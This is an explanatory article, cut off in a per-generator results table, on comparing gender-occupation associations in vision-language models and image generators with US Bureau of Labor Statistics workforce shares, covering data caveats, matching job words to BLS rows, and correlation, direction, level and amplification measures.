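# Comparing occupational gender associations in vision-language models with US Bureau of Labor Statistics workforce data

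## What is compared, and where the comparison came from

Vision-language models are AI systems that process images and text together. They learn largely from pictures and captions on the internet, and come to associate some occupations with women and others with men. Researchers often compare these associations with employment data, most often US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures on the share of women in each occupation.

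In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) showed four models pictures of faceless hairdressers and made them label each one "male" or "female". The models labeled 88 to 97% of the pictures "male". Women are 92.0% of US hairdressers in the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2025.

The comparison measures how closely a model's association between a job and a gender matches the actual gender make-up of that job's workforce. The wide gap for hairdressers suggests that models do not simply reproduce who does the work, but it does not show what they reproduce instead.

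### Three kinds of model

The name "vision-language model" covers systems with quite different outputs, and only some of those outputs look anything like a percentage of women.

A contrastive encoder scores how well a picture and a piece of text match. The best-known one is CLIP, from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained two networks on them together, one for images and one for text. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training raised each picture's score with its own caption and lowered its score with the other 32,767. Nobody had to label the pictures by job or gender, so CLIP's associations with "hairdresser" come from how people paired words and pictures online.

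*VISOGENDER* (Hall, Abrantes and colleagues, 2023) uses two common methods to test a vision-language model for gender associations. One method gives the model a photo of a doctor and two captions, one with "his" and one with "her", and checks which caption scores higher. The other gives it one gender-neutral caption and a set of photos, and checks whether the photos of men or women rank higher.

A generative VLM takes an image and a question and answers in text. It turns patches of the image into vectors and runs them through the same layers that process the words, as Marin-Llobet and colleagues explain. LLaVA, one of the four models in the hairdresser test, works this way. *OmniGen-AR* (2026) describes it as a pretrained vision encoder aligned with a large language model. Researchers can read the model's answer or the probabilities it gives to "his" and "her" as the next word. The choice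 matters because, if a model always outputs its most likely word, a 55-to-45 lean toward "his" produces "his" every time.

An image generator turns a text prompt into a picture. To test one, researchers generate many pictures of "a hairdresser", judge the gender of the person in each, and calculate the percentage of women or men. This percentage is the easiest model output to compare with a workforce figure. Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, encodes its prompts with the text encoder from CLIP, a contrastive model, as *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) points out. Gender associations in CLIP's text vectors can therefore affect the pictures.

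The meaning of "vision-language model" varies. *Argus-Unified* (2026) uses the term only for systems that can interpret images but not generate them, and calls newer models that do both "unified". A researcher could test a unified model both by asking it questions about images and by having it generate images, and the two results may differ.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

A contrastive encoder computes its match score from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each stand for a word, a sentence or an image. Training places the embeddings of things with related meanings near each other. An embedding with only two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows align. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

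Suppose (the numbers are invented) that "woman" sits at (0.6, 0.8), "man" at (0.8, 0.6) and "hairdresser" at (0.28, 0.96). All three arrows have length 1, so the cosine is just the product of the first numbers plus the product of the second numbers:

- hairdresser and woman: 0.28 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.936
- hairdresser and man: 0.28 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.6 = 0.800

The difference, 0.136, measures how strongly "hairdresser" is associated with women. A "carpenter" at (0.96, 0.28) would get −0.136, an equally strong association with men. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. CLIP places images and texts in a single space, so one of the arrows can represent a photograph. In an example from *Generative Models* (2026), the text "a photo of a cat" lands close to an actual photo of a cat.

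A score of 0.136 is not a percentage, and the method doesn't specify what score an occupation that is 92% women should have. The comparison can therefore show whether occupations with higher scores employ a higher percentage of women, but not whether a given score is correct.

### Judging gender from a picture

Observers have to judge the gender of people in photographs and generated pictures by their looks, because nobody can ask the people in the photographs how they identify, and the people in generated pictures don't exist. Hall and colleagues use the term "perceived gender presentation" for the gender that an annotator infers from facial features, hair, clothing and other signals. It may differ from the person's own identity.

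Nearly all of these studies sort people into two gender categories, mainly because BLS does. Kay, Matuszek and Munson gave this reason for limiting their annotators to two genders in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015). Using only two categories leaves nonbinary people out of both sides of the comparison.

The people who label images also bring their own assumptions about gender. Kay and colleagues asked three online workers to label the gender of the person in each image, with "unknown" as an option. For firefighters, the workers reached a majority label on only 64% of the images. Most of these showed dark silhouettes in uniform, which some workers marked "male" anyway. The researchers dropped firefighters from the study. They also dropped hairdressers, since too many pictures included a client. They decided against asking the workers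 which person was the hairdresser because the answer might depend on which gender the worker expected a hairdresser to be.

### The studies of 2015 to 2018

Kay and colleagues studied Google's image search, but later work on image generators resembles their design most closely. They started from 535 BLS occupations, found usable search terms for 96, and kept 45 after labelling the top 100 images for each. Women were somewhat underrepresented in the images. For an occupation with 50% women, they give the expected share in the images as "about 45%", although their odds ratio of 0.77 works out to 43.5%. The images also seemed to exaggerate gender imbalances, with male-dominated jobs looking even more male than they are, but the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.06 in the test that compared the two statistical models).

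The next step took the question from pictures to words. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, used GloVe, a ready-made set of word embeddings built from 840 billion words of web text. For each of 50 job words $w$ they computed

$$s(w)=\frac{\text{mean}_{f\in F}\cos(w,f)-\text{mean}_{m\in M}\cos(w,m)}{\text{std-dev}_{x\in F\cup M}\cos(w,x)}$$

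where $F$ holds eight female words ("woman", "she", "daughter" and so on) and $M$ eight male ones. This is the subtraction from the hairdresser example, averaged over several words and divided by the spread of the cosines. They then set the scores against the BLS shares for 2015. The correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean that all the points lie on a straight line. The journal *Science* published the work in 2017 under the title *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*.

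That number is remarkable for a program trained only on which words occur near each other. The draft calls the job associations "veridical" (true to the facts) but treats a link between women and the arts, found in much the same way, as a bias. So it was hard to say from the start whether a gender association was knowledge or prejudice.

The 0.90 correlation may not generalize. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports a correlation of 0.57 in a similar test with official UK figures, but it also used different occupations and gender words, so the drop can't be attributed to the workforce figures alone. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) reports that, in another set of embeddings, the fitted line passes through the origin, so occupations with about as many women as men show no measurable gender lean. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman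 is to Homemaker?* (2016) used crowd ratings of how stereotypical each job is instead of workforce data, and reports a rank correlation of 0.51.

In 2018 two teams independently began using BLS figures to study coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. In one test sentence a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late". "She" refers to the paramedic, and so should "he" if the pronoun is swapped.

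In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018), Zhao, Wang and colleagues built WinoBias, a set of 3,160 such sentences about 40 occupations. They used the BLS shares to label each sentence, so a female pronoun for a nurse (90% women) counts as stereotypical and a male one as anti-stereotypical. Three programs scored an average of 21.1 points higher on the stereotypical sentences, on a 100-point accuracy scale. But the labels don't record how large each majority is, so editors, at 52% women, become a female job, and salespeople, at 48%, a male one. The labels also reflect who holds a job, whereas "stereotype" usually means what people believe about it. Even so, *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) still calls WinoBias foundational.

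Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in a paper also called *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, kept the BLS percentages. Their test set, Winogender, has 720 sentences covering 60 occupations. The programs' preference for female over male pronouns correlated with the BLS percentages at 0.55 for one program and 0.31 for each of the other two, well below 0.90. For example, women were 38.5% of US managers, but only 5.18% of the mentions of "manager" in a large collection of web news were female, and none of the three programs linked any managers with women. *WinoPron* (2024) later objected that the analysis uses pronouns as a stand-in for social gender and looks only at "he" and "she".

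The same year, the Pew Research Center returned to image search with *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (Lam, Broderick and colleagues, 2018), which ran a gender classifier over more than 10,000 images for 105 jobs. Men were 60% of the people in the images and 54% of the people employed in those jobs. The six-point gap should be read with care because larger occupations count for more in the 54%, while each job supplied at most 100 images. Comparisons within a single job avoid this problem, and some showed large gaps. Women were 10% of the chief executives in the images and 28% of actual chief executives.

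In heavily male occupations, however, Lam and colleagues found that the images understated the imbalance. Women were 9% of the plumbers in the images but only 2% of actual plumbers. Google's results may have changed since 2013, but the classifier could also be responsible. It was right on 88% of a sample of search images. If it misclassifies men and women equally often, it would report 13.5% women for a set of plumbers with 2% women, so error alone could explain the reported 9%. Such errors pull every occupation's measured share of women toward 50% and can hide real exaggeration.

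### Three choices

Anyone who makes this comparison has to choose a workforce figure, a score for the model and a test of agreement.

Official job categories rarely match the words people use, so choosing a workforce figure involves more than picking a year and a country. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer" because their embeddings had no entries for phrases. Kay and colleagues discarded most categories because they had no plain search term.

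The score can be a difference of cosines, a word, a probability or a share of pictures, and the same model can give different results depending on the score used. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues asked only what the person in the picture was doing, three of their four models almost never mentioned a gender.

Different measures of agreement can lead to different conclusions from the same data. The web news counts that Rudinger and colleagues used correlate with the BLS shares at 0.67, but they underestimate the share of women in most occupations. If an image generator showed exactly half the true share of women in every occupation, its correlation with the workforce data would be 1, even though 54% of the hairdressers it showed would be men.

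## The share of women in an occupation, as BLS measures it

Most comparisons between a model and the workforce take their figures from Table 11 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' yearly set of tables, which begins with *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*. Table 11 lists several hundred occupations, with the number of people employed in each and the percentage who are women.

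### Who is in the figure

BLS takes its figures from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly household survey that the Census Bureau carries out for it. The survey covers what BLS calls the "civilian noninstitutional population age 16 and over", which excludes soldiers on active duty, prisoners and residents of nursing homes. Table 11 therefore has no row for soldiers, although "soldier" is an obvious prompt for an image generator.

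Interviewers ask what kind of work each person does, and coders match the answer to an occupation on a standard list. The code depends on the work rather than the employer, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Documentation*, so an accountant at a hospital counts as an accountant. Someone with two jobs counts once, under the main job, so a student who works in a shop all week and babysits on Saturdays counts as a shop worker. The table includes only people aged 16 and over.

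BLS calculates "percent women" from a headcount of employed people, including the self-employed. Someone who works five hours a week counts the same as someone who works fifty. In 2025, BLS estimated that 76.9 million of the 163.5 million employed people were women, or 47.1%. Women's share of hours worked would be lower than their share of workers in any occupation where they work part-time more often than men.

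The accuracy of the occupation codes depends on the answers people give, and one member of a household often answers for the others. A man who works in a restaurant kitchen may be coded as a "cook" or a "chef" depending on how his wife describes his job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2018) lists differences in how people interpret the questions, along with processing mistakes, among the sources of error that it can't fully measure.

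### The 2025 edition and its small numbers

The federal government shutdown prevented the October 2025 survey, so the 2025 figures average 11 months instead of 12. BLS warns that this makes them "not strictly comparable" with other years. For most occupations, the missing month matters much less than the sample size.

The sample has 60,000 eligible households, the same as in 1981. BLS told Congress in its *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026) that the response rate has dropped from the low 90s to the upper 60s, in percent, over the last 15 years. Each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from about 2,100 twenty years ago.

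Dividing an occupation's employment by 3,500 gives a rough idea of how many people in it the survey reaches each month. If $p$ is the share of women among $n$ respondents, the standard error (the typical distance between the sample's share and the true one) is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The table below applies this to five occupations, next to the shares that the Bureau of Labor Statistics printed for 2024 and 2025.

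| Occupation | Respondents per month (approx.) | Women, 2024 | Women, 2025 | Standard error for one month (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiters and waitresses | 501 | 67.8% | 69.8% | 2.1 |
| Hairdressers, hairstylists, and cosmetologists | 213 | 91.3% | 92.0% | 1.9 |
| Chefs and head cooks | 147 | 21.6% | 26.4% | 3.6 |
| Financial clerks, all other | 46 | 60.9% | 41.9% | 7.3 |
| Public safety telecommunicators | 26 | 59.2% | 71.3% | 8.9 |

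The error in a yearly average is smaller than these one-month values because new households join the survey every month, but larger than it would be with 11 separate samples because each household stays in for several months at a time. The formula also assumes a simple random sample, which the survey is not. The share for hairdressers barely moved in a year, while the share for "financial clerks, all other" fell by 19 percentage points. The actual workforce is unlikely to have changed that fast, so sampling and coding probably explain most of the drop.

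BLS prints a dash instead of percentages when an occupation has fewer than 50,000 people. This rule excludes jobs that researchers might want to test, including actors (43,000 people), athletes (44,000), fashion designers (44,000), economists (34,000) and dancers (18,000 with choreographers). The set also changes from year to year. The row that combines models with product demonstrators had a figure in 2024 but not in 2025, when statisticians were just large enough to be included. The percentages for an occupation of exactly 50,000 people are based on about 14 respondents a month, so a printed percentage can still be very rough. For statisticians, at 32.8% women, the one-month standard error is about 12 percentage points.

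Skincare specialists are above the threshold, yet their listed share of women rose from 95.2% in 2024 to 100.0% in 2025, out of 113,000 people. The formula above can't measure the uncertainty in the 2025 figure, because it gives an error of zero when $p$ is 1. A researcher can instead calculate how large the share of men could be if the survey found none. With 32 respondents, it could be as high as about 9% (at the 95% confidence level). If 100 different skincare specialists took part over the year, the limit would be about 3%. In both cases, "100.0%" means only that the survey found no men, so a researcher shouldn't count a model as wrong for showing a few. The same applies to the 0.0% figure for women among bricklayers and stonemasons, which was 2.9% in 2024.

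Table 11 has no margins of error. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Understanding Standard Errors (SEs) and Confidence Intervals* directs users to a database of standard errors, but it covers only January 2026 and later, not the 2025 averages. The missing margins don't matter for the largest gaps between models and the workforce. When a model labels nine in ten hairdressers male, an error of two points in the 92.0% share of women is irrelevant. The margins do matter for claims about a five-point gap in a job like chef, where the workforce figure moved by almost that much in a year.

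### From a job word to a BLS title

Researchers prompt models with everyday job words, but BLS classifies people under titles such as "Laborers and freight, stock, and material movers, hand", so they have to match each word to a title. Several of the most common job words fit two titles with very different shares of women. The last column below gives the combined share for each pair, weighted by the number of people under each title.

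| Everyday word | BLS title | Employed, 2025 | Women | Both rows pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 1,392,000 | 86.4% | 54.9% |
| | Janitors and building cleaners | 2,341,000 | 36.2% | |
| Chef | Chefs and head cooks | 516,000 | 26.4% | 40.3% |
| | Cooks | 2,099,000 | 43.7% | |
| Doctor | Surgeons | 73,000 | 25.9% | 40.5% |
| | Other physicians | 929,000 | 41.7% | |
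| Hair cutter | Hairdressers, hairstylists, and cosmetologists | 747,000 | 92.0% | 80.2% |
| | Barbers | 141,000 | 17.7% | |

Suppose an image generator shows women in 42% of its pictures of "a chef". That is nearly 16 points above women's share of the BLS occupation "chefs and head cooks", and a researcher might conclude that the developers had overcorrected for a stereotype. But it is within two points of women's share of "cooks". The title "chefs and head cooks" is closer to the word "chef", but people also use that word for anyone who cooks in a restaurant, including in the captions that a model learns from.

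For "cleaner," the choice of BLS row can change whether the models appear to agree with the workforce data. Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested four models on pictures of faceless cleaners, and all four labeled 98% of them male. A faceless person with a mop could be either a maid or a janitor. The study used the row for maids, who are 86.4% women, so the models appear to contradict the data. If the row for janitors is the right one, most of the workers are men, and the models' usual label at least matches the majority.

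The same doubt applies to the hairdressers. A model shown someone cutting hair isn't given the word "hairdresser", and could take the scene for a barbershop, where 82.3% of the workers are men. But there are more than five hairdressers for every barber, so about 80% of the workers in the two occupations combined are women. Even if the pictures gave no hint of which trade they showed, models that answer "male" 88 to 97% of the time would still be far from that figure. Pooling the rows is a useful test because it leaves a large mismatch for hairdressers but makes the one for cleaners much smaller.

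Some job titles are gendered. BLS counts waiters and waitresses in one row, at 69.8% women, but many English speakers use "waiter" only for men. A generator that draws men for "a waiter" may just be reflecting the word's meaning, so "server" would be a fairer prompt for that row. "Nurse" is easier to match to BLS data because registered nurses (87.3%), licensed practical nurses (89.9%) and nurse practitioners (90.5%) have similar shares of women, so the choice of row hardly affects the result.

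### Four ways to get the number

The simplest way to match an occupation word to BLS data is to pick one row and state which one. Readers can then look it up or redo the comparison with a different row. However, a single row may cover only part of what the word means.

When an occupation covers several BLS rows, their average should be weighted by the number of people in each row. A simple mean of hairdressers and barbers gives about 55% women, which would make cutting hair a balanced occupation, but the weighted mean is 80.2%. For doctors, the simple mean is 33.8% and the weighted mean is 40.5%, because surgeons are a small minority of physicians. Even the weighted mean leaves out some doctors, since BLS prints dashes instead of percentages for radiologists and emergency physicians.

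A third way is to use the total for a whole occupational group. Marin-Llobet and colleagues give 49.4% women for "scientist", which is the figure for all life, physical, and social science occupations, including psychologists, laboratory technicians and workplace safety inspectors. Pooling only the five rows that have "scientists" in the title and a printed percentage gives 43.8%. Scientists would count as fairly balanced on either figure, but the difference can be much larger in other groups. Healthcare practitioners as a whole are 75.3% women, which would be a poor estimate for surgeons.

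Researchers can also have a language model retrieve the figures. This saves time with a long list of occupations, but the output may mix editions, countries or rows without any sign of it. For example, 21.6% and 26.4% are both BLS figures for chefs, from consecutive years. A retrieved figure is useful only with the correct row and year, and checking those takes about as long as copying them from the table.

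Whichever way they choose, researchers should settle the pairing before they see the model's output. Otherwise they may look for a better row only when the first one gives an awkward result.

### Checking one published list

Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite Table 11 for 2025 as the source of their study's 15 workforce figures, so the figures can be checked against it. Thirteen are in the table, and nine or ten of those are straightforward, such as firefighters at 5.1%, librarians at 84.9% and registered nurses at 87.3%.

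A few other job titles match their BLS rows only loosely. The 93.2% for "babysitter" is the figure for childcare workers, a row that includes day-care staff and excludes most teenagers who babysit for pocket money. The 7.7% for "delivery driver" comes from a row of 3.6 million people that also includes long-distance truckers. Couriers and messengers, who also make deliveries, are 28.7% women. Both choices are defensible, and using another row would not change whether women or men are the majority in either occupation.

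The remaining two figures, 66.0% for florists and 98.0% for makeup artists, don't match any suitable row. BLS calls florists "floral designers" and estimates that there were 49,000 of them in 2025, just under the threshold, so the table shows a dash instead of a percentage. Makeup artists have no row of their own and most likely belong with "other personal appearance workers", a group of 31,000 that also has a dash. The paper's appendix covers its prompts, word lists and extra experiments but doesn't match its 15 job words to BLS titles, so the origin of the two numbers is unclear. They could come from an earlier edition or another survey.

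This matters even though it affects only two of the 15 occupations, because makeup artists are the only occupation that all four models clearly labeled female, and the study's labels for the occupations depend on the workforce figure. Florists, at 66.0%, fall into its neutral category, which ends at 70%. If the true share were 72%, they would be a female-stereotyped job that every model labeled mostly male. The main finding, that models answer "male" for jobs that women mostly do, doesn't depend on either figure, because hairdressers and babysitters are enough to support it.

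### Splitting occupations at 50%

Many tests record only whether the percentage is above or below 50%. WinoBias, the 2018 set of test sentences, labeled its occupations this way. The method is easy to apply, but it can give a very inaccurate assessment of a model.

In 2025, 53.7% of financial managers and 95.0% of dental hygienists were women, so a 50% cutoff labels both occupations female-dominated. Suppose a generator shows 45% women among its financial managers and 55% among its dental hygienists. Scored on these labels, it would be wrong about financial managers, where its share of women is about 9 percentage points too low, and right about dental hygienists, where its share is 40 points too low.

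Labels are also unstable for occupations near 50% women. Advertising sales agents went from 54.0% women in 2024 to 44.0% in 2025, so their label would change from female to male. The label for the financial clerks in the table of standard errors would change in the same way. Purchasing agents (outside retail, wholesale and farming) are exactly 50.0% women and would get no label. The survey includes about 85 of them each month, which is so few that it gives almost no indication of whether the true share is above or below 50%.

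Using 50% as the threshold between male-dominated and female-dominated occupations is also debatable. Women are 47.1% of all employed people and 48.8% of food service managers. Under that threshold, food service management counts as male-dominated even though its share of women is slightly higher than that of the workforce as a whole.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues reduce this problem by using three categories: under 30% women, over 70%, and neutral in between. Financial managers and dental hygienists therefore get different labels. But the new boundaries have the same problem on a smaller scale. Waiters and waitresses are neutral at 69.8% women, and an increase of a quarter of a percentage point would make the job female-stereotyped. Using the percentages instead of labels avoids the problem altogether. If a test needs labels, leaving out occupations near a boundary is safer.

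### When another source would serve better

The obvious alternative to Table 11 is the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million addresses a year. Its much larger sample makes it the better choice for small occupations such as florists, especially in the editions that combine five years of answers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Sex by Occupation for the Civilian Employed Population 16 Years and Over* (2026) gives a margin of error for every estimate and counts physicians and surgeons together, which is closer to what people mean by "doctor". It lists men and women separately, so a researcher has to calculate the share of women from two estimates. Estimates for small areas can still be imprecise. In one set of 2024 estimates for a small area, the count of registered nurses of one sex is 1,643, plus or minus 624. For large occupations nationally, the two surveys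 should lead to the same conclusion, and Table 11 has the advantage that most earlier studies used it.

Table 11 gives the share of women and the share of Black workers in an occupation, but not the share of Black women, so it can't support comparisons that combine gender with race. Multiplying the first two shares wouldn't reliably give the third, because gender balance differs between racial groups. Women were 51% of employed Black people in 2025 and 46% of employed White people. A researcher checking whether a generator shows too few Black women as lawyers needs the individual survey records, which both surveys release in anonymous form.

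The newest edition of the data is not the right one for every question. Women were 28% of chief executives in the figures that the Pew Research Center used in 2018, and 33.0% in 2025. The 2025 figure is the right one for checking whether a generator's pictures fit today's workforce. To check whether the model reflects the world in its training data, it would be fairer to use an average over the years the training photographs date from, though nobody knows exactly which years those are.

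BLS figures also cover only the United States, while models learn from pictures and captions from all over the world. The gender balance of an occupation can differ a good deal between countries. US figures make sense for a product that Americans use, or for English prompts about American settings, but they are a poor standard for prompts in Polish or Japanese, for which the national labor force survey would be better. Such surveys often use different job categories, so the matching has to be redone.

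## Three meanings of agreement, tested on generated images

A researcher who knows the share of women in each occupation still has to decide what counts as a match. For example, five occupations might have workforces that are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% women, while an image generator shows women in 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45% of its pictures of those occupations. The generator ranks the occupations correctly, but it shows women at half their workforce share in every one and never as a majority. A study could report perfect agreement or a severe failure, depending on the test.

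### Rank, direction and level

Rank agreement means that the model orders occupations from most male to most female as the workforce does. Most studies check it with Pearson's correlation. If $w_i$ is the workforce share of women in occupation $i$ and $m_i$ is the generator's share, both in percent, then

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (w_i-\bar w)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (w_i-\bar w)^2\,\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

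where the bars mark averages over the occupations. In the example, the workforce shares differ from their average by −40, −20, 0, 20 and 40 points, and the generator's by −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20. The top of the fraction is 2,000 and the bottom is √(4,000 × 1,000), also 2,000, so r = 1. Halving every share makes no difference, because r depends only on how closely the points follow a rising straight line, not on where the line lies or how steep it is.

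Kendall's tau is a purer test of order. It takes every pair of occupations and checks whether the generator gives the higher share of women to the same one as the workforce does:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs in the right order, $D$ the number in the wrong order and $n$ the number of occupations. (Ties need a corrected version.) The five occupations make ten pairs, all in the right order, so tau is 1. A generator that showed 1, 2, 3, 4 and 99% women would also have a tau of 1, but its r would be only 0.73.

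Agreement in direction means both shares lie on the same side of 50%, or $(m_i-50)(w_i-50)>0$. The example generator agrees in direction for the two male-dominated occupations but not for the two female-dominated ones. The test doesn't apply to the occupation with 50% women, since it lies on neither side.

Level agreement is the strictest test. It uses the gap $m_i-w_i$, which here is −5, −15, −25, −35 and −45 percentage points, an average of −25. Positive and negative gaps can cancel out, so it's safer to average their absolute values.

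Image generators suit the level test because a set of their pictures gives a percentage directly, although that percentage depends on the prompt and the number of pictures. Near 50%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points with 25 pictures and 5 with 100.

A Finnish comparison looks a lot like the invented example. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) sorted occupations into five bands by the share of women in Finland's workforce and counted the women in pictures from two generators, Ideogram and DALL-E 3.

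| Occupations in Finland | Women in Ideogram's pictures | Women in DALL-E 3's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% women | 98.3% | 46.8% |
| Mostly women | 64.8% | 8.9% |
| Balanced | 48.4% | 3.2% |
| Mostly men | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Under 10% women | 7.6% | 1.8% |

DALL-E 3 orders nine of the ten pairs of bands correctly (tau = 0.8), but it doesn't show a female majority even where women hold over 90% of the jobs. Ideogram passes the tests of order and direction, and its shares fall within the real range for every band. The bands are wide, so this is a lenient test of level, but it shows that a generator can come close to the workforce figures.

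### Amplification

Amplification means that the generator's share lies further from 50% than the workforce share, on the same side. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), an early comparison with BLS data, describes it as a real imbalance that becomes exaggerated, possibly until it looks universal. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, used a formula that also works with workforce shares:

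$$A_i=|m_i-50|-|w_i-50|$$

The example generator scores +5 and +15 for the occupations with 10 and 30% women, which is amplification. It scores −5 and −35 for those with 70 and 90% women. In both of these, it turned a female majority into a minority, yet the negative scores would count as a reduced imbalance. Seshadri and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out occupations that switch sides. In the example, this would leave only the two male-dominated occupations, with an average of +10, and exclude the two largest level gaps. An amplification score should therefore be accompanied by the number of occupations that switched.

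Measured amplification also depends on the baseline. Seshadri and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion with its own training pictures instead of the workforce, and found an average amplification of 12.57 points across 62 occupations. But captions often mention gender when it is unusual for the job ("female mechanic"), while the test prompts don't. When they kept only captions that resembled the prompts and had no gender words, the average fell to 4.35 points. So a generator can exaggerate the workforce's imbalance while staying fairly close to the relevant part of its training data.

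### Thirteen generators and one high correlation

In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) ran all of these tests except the direction test on commercial generators from eight companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon. Contreras works for Aymara, which makes the study's testing software.

The software produced 75 prompts: 25 for stereotypically male professions ("male-typed" below), 25 for stereotypically female ones ("female-typed") and 25 for professions without a strong stereotype ("mixed"). Each prompt described a person at work in a particular setting, without gendered words. Every generator got each prompt once, in July or August 2025. The generators refused ten requests, which left 965 images.

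A language model then judged whether the person in each image was a man. A human checked 140 of the images and agreed with the model on 135 (96.4%). Most of the disagreements involved unclear cues, such as a hidden face, where the human was more willing to guess. Since the only possible verdicts were "man" and "not a man", unclear images are counted with the women, and the true share of men may be slightly higher than reported.

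Contreras had four language models look up US workforce shares for each profession, mainly from BLS, and took the median. The models' answers for a profession typically differed by about four points, which is small compared with the main results, although several models can make the same mistake.

Across the 74 professions with a US figure, the share of men in the images correlated with their share in the workforce at r = .87. Contreras reads this as a sign that the generators closely mirror society. However, the correlation was only .39 within male-typed professions, .45 within female-typed professions and .55 within mixed professions.

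The drop comes mostly from how the study chose its professions. The prompts covered two groups of professions at opposite ends and one in the middle, with workforces averaging 81.1, 49.8 and 17.0% men. In the paper's analysis of variance, differences between the groups account for 81% of the variation in workforce shares. A generator can therefore score highly by getting each profession's group right, even if it captures none of the differences within groups.

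Suppose a crude generator drew the same share of men for every profession in a group, matching the real generators' published averages: 93.0% for male-typed professions, 68.3% for mixed ones and 22.5% for female-typed ones. It would draw as many men for surgeons as for bricklayers, yet its correlation with the workforce data would be about .89, slightly above the real generators' .87. The headline correlation is therefore no evidence that the real generators distinguish between professions within each group.

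The within-group correlations are better evidence. They are positive but probably understate the real relationship. Each profession's share comes from at most 13 pictures, so its standard error can reach 14 points, about as much as the workforce shares vary within a group. For male-typed professions, 93% of the pictures show men, so most professions are near 100% male, which also leaves little variation to correlate.

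The .87 is also a figure for all 13 generators pooled together. Each generator made only one picture per profession, so the study has no percentages for a single generator in a single profession, such as plumbers, and can test an individual generator's level only across whole groups of professions.

### More men in every group

The paper's main claim is that generators amplify occupational stereotypes. Its own averages give a more lopsided result.

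| Professions | Men in the US workforce | Men in the images | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male-typed | 81.1% | 93.0% | +11.9 |
| Mixed | 49.8% | 68.3% | +18.5 |
| Female-typed | 17.0% | 22.5% | +5.5 |

Men are over-represented in all three groups. For female-typed professions, the text instead says that men's share of the generated images was 5.61 percentage points below the workforce baseline. This looks like a misread minus sign. The underlying table lists amplification, so −5.61 means that the images lean less toward women than the workforce does.

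The lowest value for any female-typed profession in that table is −60.42. If that meant the images showed 60 points fewer men than the workforce has, men would have to make up at least 60% of that profession, but they make up no more than 47.25% of any female-typed profession. The images must therefore show a far higher share of men than the workforce has.

Contreras found clear amplification for male-typed professions (p = .0001). The change for female-typed professions was not statistically significant (p = .15), so the extra men there could be due to chance. The amplification analysis leaves out the mixed professions, which had the largest gap, because a group that averages 50% has almost no imbalance to amplify.

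Pure amplification would mean more men in male-typed jobs and fewer in female-typed ones, while a pure male default would mean more men in every group. The three gaps fit a male default better, but there are signs of amplification too. Percentage points are a poor unit here because the share of men in male-typed jobs can rise by only 19 points before it reaches 100%. The number of men per woman has no such limit. In male-typed jobs, it rises from 4.3 in the workforce to 13.3 in the images, about three times as many. It slightly more than doubles in mixed jobs and grows by a factor of 1.4 in female-typed jobs. A uniform male default would multiply it by roughly the same factor in each group, so the larger factor where men already dominate suggests that there is amplification on top of the default.

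This is only a rough calculation from group averages, which combine very different generators. For mixed professions, seven of the 13 generators produced pictures of men 80 to 96% of the time and the other six 40 to 60% of the time, so none was close to the pooled 68.3%.

### The generators one by one

For each generator, Contreras computed amplification as a relative change. With $d_L$ for the workforce's distance from 50% men and $d_M$ for the generator's, the score for a group of professions is

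$$\left(\frac{d_M}{d_L}-1\right)\times 100$$

and the combined score is the average of the male-typed and female-typed groups.

Images from Runway's Gen-4 showed 96% men for male-typed professions, which is 46 points from an even split, compared with 31.06 in the workforce. The ratio is 46 / 31.06 = 1.481, for a score of +48.1%. For female-typed professions the images showed 4% men, also 46 points from even, compared with 32.97 in the workforce, for a score of +39.5%. The average of the two scores is +43.8%, which matches the published figure. Images from Amazon's Nova Canvas showed 64% men for male-typed professions and 37.5% for female-typed ones, which are 14 and 12.5 points from even. The scores are −54.9% and −62.1%, and their average of −58.5% also matches the published figure.

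The table below gives the share of men in each generator's images. "Gap" is the average absolute difference between that share and the share of men in the workforce across the three groups, calculated from the published shares.

| Generator | Male-typed | Mixed | Female-typed | All images | Gap (points) | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-4 | 96% | 40% | 4% | 46.7% | 13 | +43.8% |
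| GPT Image 1 | 96% | 88% | 16% | 66.7% | 18 | +25.6% |
| Imagen 4 and Imagen 4 Ultra (each) | 96% | 44% | 16% | 52.0% | 7 | +25.6% |
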